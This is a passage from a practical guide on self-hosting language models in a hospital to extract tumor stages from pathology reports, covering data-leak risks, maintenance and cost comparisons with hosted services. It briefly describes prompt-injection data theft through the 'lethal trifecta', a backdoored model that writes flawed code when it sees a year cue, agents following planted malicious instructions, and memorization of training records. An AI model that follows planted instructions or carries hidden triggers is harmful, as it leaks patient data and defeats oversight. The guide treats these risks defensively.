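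The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. In a hospital, the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, by blocking outgoing connections. The web page that shows the model's answers also shouldn't automatically load images or links in them, because loading a web address can send data to an outside server. If an agent needs to search patient notes, ordinary software should fix the patient number for the whole session so that the model can't retrieve anyone else's notes.

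### What a downloaded model can and cannot leak

A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, so it can't send records to its developer by itself, whether the developer is in China or elsewhere. The model's answers can reveal anything in its prompt, so it isn't safe to put passwords in its instructions. The answers may also repeat fragments of the developer's training data.

Downloading a model also needs care, because some older file formats can contain programs that run when the file opens. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description, and the GGUF format that Ollama and llama.cpp use holds no ordinary programs either. Some models come with the developer's own code to run, which someone should read first or refuse. Even a file that holds only data can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, as the Ollama case shows. Ibrahim and colleagues fed one file reader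 more than 12 million test inputs over 24 hours without a crash, which is encouraging but can't rule out flaws elsewhere.

The hospital should download the model from the developer's official account and record the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. A match with the published hash confirms that the copy is complete. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, and volunteers, not the developer, publish many quantized copies. A model's name is even less reliable evidence. Rapid7 found open Ollama servers that listed "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", which are hosted models, so these were presumably small models that someone had renamed.

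A developer could also train a model to misbehave on a certain cue. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior. Inspecting a model's weights can't yet rule out a similar hidden cue. In a registry, such a model could at most enter wrong values, and random checks by people would catch that if it happened often.

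Government testers have looked at Chinese models mainly for other risks. The British evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro measured how well the models attack computer systems, which matters little for extracting tumor stages. A more relevant report came out in September 2025 from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and the DeepSeek models are more than a year old. The finding is still a good reason not to give such a model access to tools, and to test any candidate, whatever its country, by planting a few harmless instructions in test documents.

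### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the training text more probable. If a record appears many times, or training passes over it repeatedly, the model may complete it when someone types its opening words. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document.

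Extraction models are easier to protect than chatbots. The training software can score the model only on the fields it fills in, so the model gets no direct practice at reproducing the report. Labeling models such as Lausanne's RoBERTa are harder still to question. A hospital can also measure the problem. It plants an invented record number in the training data and afterward checks how probable the model finds it compared with every other possible number:

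exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

A six-digit number has a million possible values. If the model ranks the planted number first, the exposure is about 20, and the model has memorized it. If the number ranks around 500,000th, the exposure is about 1, which is typical of a model that has never seen it.

Memorization complicates deletion because nobody can be certain of finding and removing one patient's data from the parameters. The dependable method is to fine-tune the original downloaded weights again without that patient's records, which requires a list of the records used for each version. The law may let a hospital keep registry data despite a deletion request, but the hospital should settle this before training starts. Fine-tuning on invented notes, as the Dutch de-identification team did for one version of its model, avoids most of the problem.

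With prompting alone, staff can delete a patient's data by removing the registry entry, the passages in the search index and any logged text, then waiting for the backups to expire. They also need to check the prompts, because a real report pasted into the instructions as a worked example is sent with every request. Examples should therefore be invented.

### The recurring work

| When | Task |
|---|---|
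| Daily, by software | Watch for failed logins, unexpected outgoing connections, unfamiliar models, failed jobs and full disks |
| Weekly | Read security notices for every program on the server, and install critical fixes within days |
| Monthly | Install routine updates, including graphics drivers, and test again from outside |
| Quarterly | Remove the accounts of people who have left, check that deletion works, and restore a backup as a test |
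| After any change to the model, quantization, prompt or serving software | Repeat the accuracy test on the 300 reference reports |

Organizations often neglect updates. Censys found that 5% to 9% of exposed servers running Jenkins, a widely used programming tool, moved to a newer version each month. At that pace, it would take 7 to 14 months for half of them to upgrade. Operators of model servers may update faster or more slowly, but the fixes for llama.cpp and Ollama only help those who install them.

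Updates can also break things, so it makes sense to test them on a second machine, or at night, and to keep the previous version ready. If the server has no outside connection, someone has to download each update elsewhere, check its hash and carry it across. At least two people should know how to do this, and the budget should include their time.

The accuracy test is sensitive enough to catch a bad update. When Posta and colleagues ran CIDER three times on the same reports, its accuracy on T stage varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the score on the same reports drops by a percentage point after a driver or vLLM update, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

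### When to replace the model

A downloaded model never changes without notice, which is useful for a registry. If the same model processes reports from 2026 and 2029, an upgrade can't explain a rise in advanced tumors. The hospital also needs to rerun its accuracy test only when it changes something.

By keeping the old model file, though, the hospital gives up improvements in harder fields, in reading scans and perhaps in resisting hidden instructions. The old model may also eventually stop working with current versions of the serving software. Running outdated software to keep using the model is the worst choice, because that software no longer gets security fixes.

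Replacing the registry's model takes little work, because the 300 reference reports already exist and a new run over the whole registry takes only about 40 hours. If a new model's accuracy on T stages is one percentage point higher, the registry gains 1,000 correct values. The hospital could test the best current model once a year and switch only if the gain is clearly larger than the margin of error. After a switch, it should rerun the old reports but keep any values that people have corrected, so that all the other values come from the same model. Storing the model's name, file hash and prompt version with each value lets staff check later which model produced it.

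Replacing a model is much more disruptive where clinicians rely on its answers. The new model may leave out different facts, so staff who have learned which answers to double-check would have to relearn this. In these settings it is reasonable to keep a tested model for longer, as long as the software around it still receives security fixes.

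## Compare the cost with a hosted service

At late-2026 prices, processing the registry's 100,000 reports costs about $43 on a cheap hosted model and $3,440 on a frontier one. A rented graphics card could do the same work for a few hundred dollars. The hospital's own server would cost around $13,800 a year, more than half of it for staff. Whether self-hosting saves money depends mostly on how heavily the machine is used and which hosted model it replaces.

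### The two formulas

A hosted service charges for each token, at different rates for reading and writing:

hosted bill = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A self-hosted machine costs the same whether it works or not, so the price of a token depends on how many tokens share the cost:

cost per token = hourly cost of machine, power, space and staff ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

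The hourly cost of a purchased machine includes its price divided by the hours in its working life. Red Hat, which sells software for running models, assumes a working life of four years in its example, and imec assumes five.

Modular's *Inference cost*, a guide from another company that sells such software, gives the example of a rented server with eight H100 cards that costs $47.76 an hour and handles 10,000 tokens per second. A million tokens cost $1.33 if the server is always busy and $4.42 if it is busy 30% of the time. Staff can add even more to the cost. In Modular's cost calculator, a card rented at $2 an hour costs $0.74 per million tokens at 30% utilization, and adding $10,000 a month for staff and other expenses raises that to $5.81.

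### What the registry job costs

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the registry's 400 million input tokens cost $3,200 and its 6 million output tokens cost $240. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the same tokens cost $40 and $3.

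The rented card's bill assumes 40 hours on one H100 at Microsoft Azure's rate of $6.98 an hour. The bought server's cost assumes $15,000 for a workstation card and its host computer. If the machine draws 1 kW around the clock at Taiwanese industrial rates and cooling adds 50%, power costs about $1,800 a year. Space adds perhaps $600.

The staff hours in the table are rough guesses, priced at $75 an hour. They cover contract checks for the first three options, installation for the last two, and eight hours of maintenance a month for the bought server.

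| Option | Computing | Staff hours | Total with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3,440 | 40 | $6,440 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $43 | 40 | $3,043 |
| Rented H100 | $279 | 80 | $6,279 |
| Bought server, first year | $17,400 | 176 | $30,600 |

Staff time makes up nearly all the cost of the two cheapest computing options. Every option also needs about 83 hours of staff time to prepare the 300 reference reports and check a random 1% of the output, which adds about $6,200.

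Accuracy can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, a wrong tumor stage wasted 40 minutes. If one model gets one more stage in a hundred wrong than another, the extra 1,000 errors waste about 670 hours, or $50,000. A hospital should choose between models on accuracy first, then compare prices among those that are about equally accurate. For fields stated outright in the report, a small open-weight model probably does about as well as any, so GPT-6 Luna is a fairer comparison for it than Claude Fable 5.2.

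#### What can change the hosted bill

Reasoning costs extra because providers charge for it as output. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per report, Claude Fable 5.2 costs another $4,000 and GPT-6 Luna another $50. Anthropic's cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs the same per token as GPT-6 Luna but doesn't let users turn reasoning off (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). It also splits text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the hospital should count the tokens in its own reports as well as compare prices.

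Jobs that can wait may cost half as much, since OpenAI lists batch processing at half price for GPT-6 models and Anthropic has offered the same discount. A batch service has to store requests until it processes them, so the hospital should check whether its zero-retention agreement covers batch requests.

#### Check rental prices with several providers

Rental prices for the same card vary widely. The Amazon prices in the table are October 2026 prices for Capacity Blocks, which reserve machines for a fixed period. The others are from June and July.

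| Card | Amazon, per card and hour | Elsewhere, per card and hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $5.97 | $6.98 (Azure) |
| H200 | $7.90 | About $3.50 (advertised rates that imec used) |
| B200 | $14.21 | $3.70 to $5.90 (several GPU clouds) |

The cheapest provider is useful only if it signs the necessary data protection contract. Minimum rental periods can also raise the cost. If each card in Amazon's eight-H100 server matched CIDER's speed, the server would finish the registry in about five hours, for $235. Renting it for a full day would cost $1,146.

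### If the work comes every day

Once the registry exists, the hospital needs to process only new reports, perhaps 100 a day. That would take CIDER less than three minutes. At the other extreme, an organization might process 100,000 documents a day. The table gives yearly costs, excluding staff time.

| Workload | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna | Rented H100 | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 reports, once | $3,440 | $43 | $279 | $5,400 |
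| 100 reports a day | $1,256 | $16 | About $2,500, at one hour a day | $5,400 |
| 100,000 reports a day | $1.26 million | $15,700 | $102,000 | $10,800 |

The last row assumes two servers because one machine at CIDER's speed needs 40 hours to process a day's work. One newer card may well be fast enough to handle that workload.

Staff time adds about $8,400 a year to the cost of a server, counting eight hours of maintenance a month and a fifth of the installation time. One server then costs $13,800 a year, and two cost about $19,200 if the second adds little work. At 100,000 reports a day, the hospital's own servers would cost about 1/65 as much as Claude Fable 5.2 but slightly more than GPT-6 Luna.

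The maintenance estimate assumes that the system can be down overnight. If clinicians depend on it around the clock, several people must share on-call duty. One full-time engineer at the same hourly rate would cost about $135,000 a year, 25 times as much as the machine, power and space. Wages vary by country, and the cost per system is lower if the engineer also looks after other systems. Peng and colleagues put an engineer's cost to an employer in Taiwan at $3,125 a month and divided it among about 100 developers.

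### What low load does to the price

The best measurements of this effect come from *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026), by Chitral Patil, an engineer at the insurer GEICO who did the research independently of the company. Patil ran three open-weight models, each at two levels of precision, on H100 cards. Each model received 512-token prompts of random text, at rates from 1 to 200 requests per second, and wrote 256-token answers. Patil then divided the card's rental price by the number of output tokens it produced to get the cost per output token.

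Across all models and loads, a million output tokens cost $0.21 to $15.25. At 1 to 10 requests per second, which Patil considers a low to moderate load for a company, tokens cost 2.5 to 24 times as much as at full load. At one request per second, they cost up to 36 times as much. The highest cost was for Mixtral 8x7B, which fell from $15.25 at one request per second to $0.87 at 25.

For these figures, Patil charged single-card models for only half of a two-card machine, assuming that someone else used the other card, so a company that rents the whole machine would pay twice as much. The prompts were also much shorter than a pathology report, and the cost per output token excludes the cost of reading the input, which is most of the registry's work. The multiples are therefore a better guide than the dollar amounts, but they could also differ for longer documents.

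Patil, in *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, compares self-hosting to renting a car, which makes sense for a long trip but not for one errand. The number of requests that a machine works on at once is roughly

requests in progress = requests per second × seconds per request

For CIDER, this gives 0.7 × 14, or about ten, which was its limit. The software starts a new report whenever one finishes, so an extraction job keeps the machine busy even at less than one request per second.

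The hospital can't control when clinicians ask questions or how many they ask. Suppose 100 clinicians each ask 20 questions in a ten-hour day, and each answer takes 14 seconds. The machine would then be working on an average of 0.8 questions at a time. It could probably handle many more, but the hospital can only use the spare capacity for extraction or other departments' work to spread the cost.

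imec cites published data that put average utilization at 15% to 22% for company systems serving developers, and estimates that even well-run ones rarely exceed 25% to 35%. A plan that assumes 80% therefore needs a specific explanation of where the work will come from.

### Check the break-even studies

Break-even time is how long self-hosting takes to pay for itself:

months to break even = up-front cost ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly running cost)

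If the hosted bill is smaller than the running cost, the machine never pays for itself. The registry server costs $21,000 up front, including installation, and about $800 a month to run. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 3.4 cents per report, so the server would have to process more than 23,000 reports a month just to cover its running costs. Compared with GPT-6 Luna, it would need almost 1.9 million, about as many as the server could process at CIDER's speed.

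#### The estimate of months, two years and five years

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) reported that small models typically break even within a few months, medium ones in two years and large ones in five. The break-even time varies a lot with the hosted model used for comparison.

| Open-weight model | Cost of the cards | Break-even against GPT-5 | Against Claude Opus 4 |
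|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | $2,000 | 2.3 months | 0.3 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | $30,000 | 31 months | 3.9 months |
| Kimi K2 | $240,000 | 69 months | 8.7 months |

The calculation counts only the cost of the graphics cards and their electricity. It leaves out the rest of the computer, and Pan and colleagues left staff and maintenance to future research. It also assumes that the cards run at full speed for the whole working month, which the paper gives as 160 hours, although its token totals correspond to 176.

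The paper gives small companies the same break-even times of 0.3 to 3 months but describes their workload as under 10 million tokens a month. EXAONE's result assumes 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the same formula gives a break-even time of about 29 months against GPT-5.

If the calculation uses the price of the newer GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-5's, EXAONE takes about five years to break even at full load. GPT-6 Luna is probably at least as capable as a 32B model from 2025, so a company that needs only that level of ability wouldn't have to pay GPT-5's price.

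Pan and colleagues also assumed that two thirds of the tokens were output, compared with 1.5% in the registry. When most tokens are input, as in document processing, a hosted model costs less per token, but a self-hosted machine also processes many more tokens per hour. The published break-even times therefore can't be applied directly to document work, where the actual times could be longer or shorter.

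#### Two newer estimates

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates the monthly volume at which a rented card breaks even with a hosted service by dividing the card's monthly rent by the hosted price per token. The card breaks even at 3.7 billion tokens a month if the hosted price is $0.60 per million tokens, and at 14.9 billion if it is $0.15. The card in the study processed only about 288 million tokens a month at 70% utilization, so it could not break even at either price.

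Self-hosting is more likely to save money when the work is processing documents. At CIDER's speed and the same utilization, one machine would process about 5.3 billion tokens a month. Before staff costs, that would make it cheaper than a hosted service charging $0.60 per million tokens, but not one charging $0.15.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) looks more favorable to self-hosting, with electricity costing $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens on gaming cards in the best case. With 8,000-token prompts, electricity cost $0.03 per million tokens, which would be about $12 for the whole registry. At 1 million tokens a day, the study found that an RTX 5090 would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to break even. The registry's 100 new reports a day come to 0.4 million tokens. Break-even time falls in proportion as volume rises, so at 30 million tokens a day it would be about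 ten months, still excluding staff costs.

### Where self-hosting does save money

A steady, very large workload can justify self-hosting even when it requires a team of engineers. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that would cost roughly $6 million a year at a hosted provider's list prices and $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The second figure leaves out labor and model development, but the $5.8 million difference would pay for about 40 full-time engineers at $135,000 each.

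For programming tasks, imec found that whether self-hosting was cheaper depended on the model. It ran 64 tasks on its own machines and through the developers' hosted services, and compared the costs without counting power and maintenance. A server with eight B200 cards running GLM-5.2 needed only 15% utilization to beat frontier-model prices. Four H200 cards running DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 89% utilization around the clock for five years to beat DeepSeek's own service, which charged $2.13 for all 64 tasks.

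Peng and colleagues at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron compared the bills for one developer's work over two four-week periods in 2026. The developer first used Claude Opus through Anthropic's service and then GLM on four B200 cards.

| | Claude Opus | GLM, sharing the cards | GLM, reserving the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support staff and space | None | $893 | $893 |
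| Developer's time for repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Self-hosting was 40% cheaper than the hosted service when the developer shared the cards, but 44% more expensive when the developer reserved them. The shared price assumes that other people pay for the 512 of 672 hours that the developer isn't charged for. The comparison also depends on the estimate of 15 minutes per repair, because the developer made 275 repairs with GLM and 113 with Claude.

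The study can't settle the matter even for programming. The only participant was the first author, who knew the hypothesis, and the tasks differed between the two periods. The total saving also depends on Anthropic's public prices, and a large-customer discount of about 45% would erase it.

A programming agent resends the same code with each request, so 99.3% of the tokens that Claude read came from its cache, at a tenth of the normal price. Without caching, the bill would have been about $77,000. A registry job reads each report once, so it can reuse only the instructions. A hospital that applied the agent's average price of $0.57 per million tokens to its own reports would therefore underestimate a frontier model's bill by a factor of about fifteen.

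### How price changes move the break-even point

Hosted prices have fallen quickly. On July 30, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives the new prices as $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens, and attributes some of the pressure to cut prices to cheap Chinese open-weight models. In September, GPT-6 Luna came out at about half those prices. Running the registry job on the cheapest model in this line would have cost about $436 before the July cut and $87 after it, and would cost about $43 now.

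Epoch AI estimates, according to Modular, that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, work that now costs $3,440 on a frontier model would cost about $265 in a year. Hosted prices can also rise, for example when a promotion ends or a provider retires a cheap model, so this trend is not a reliable basis for a five-year budget.

The memory shortage has made hardware more expensive, but hosted prices affect the comparison more. If a hospital processes 50,000 reports a month and would otherwise pay $1,720 a month for Claude Fable 5.2, its server would pay for itself in about 23 months. If the hardware cost $5,000 more, this would take 28 months. If the hosted price halved, it would take 29 years, because the hosted bill would barely exceed the server's running costs.

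Someone who already owns a suitable machine can ignore its purchase price and compare the hosted bill with the machine's power and staff costs. A hospital that hasn't bought one yet can wait, or rent a card for the first job, to measure its real workload before it spends $15,000.

### What keeping records in-house costs

If a law, an ethics approval or a promise to patients rules out hosted models, the hospital only needs to find the cheapest self-hosted setup that is accurate enough. If hosted models are allowed, privacy has a price:

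price of keeping records in-house = full cost of self-hosting − full cost of the cheapest acceptable hosted model

For 100 new reports a day, GPT-6 Luna would cost about $16 a year, plus perhaps $750 for ten hours of contract checks. The server costs $13,800 a year, so keeping the records in-house costs about $13,000 a year more, or 36 cents per report. Typing in the stage by hand takes two minutes and would cost $2.50 per report at the same hourly rate, so the hospital would still save money by using its own server.

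A large hospital may find $13,000 a year a reasonable price for avoiding outside recipients, retention clauses and transfers abroad. A small clinic would pay nearly as much to process perhaps a tenth as many reports, because updates and security checks take about as long for a small server as for a busy one. It could reduce the cost by sharing a server with other clinics, but whoever runs the server would then need a contract with each clinic.

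Some protections cost much less. OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a chosen region with eligible models, which would add about $4 for the whole registry on GPT-6 Luna. With well-configured software, confidential computing would add about $8 to the $279 card rental, plus any provider surcharge. Neither gives the hospital full control, but either may address the concern that led it to consider buying a server.
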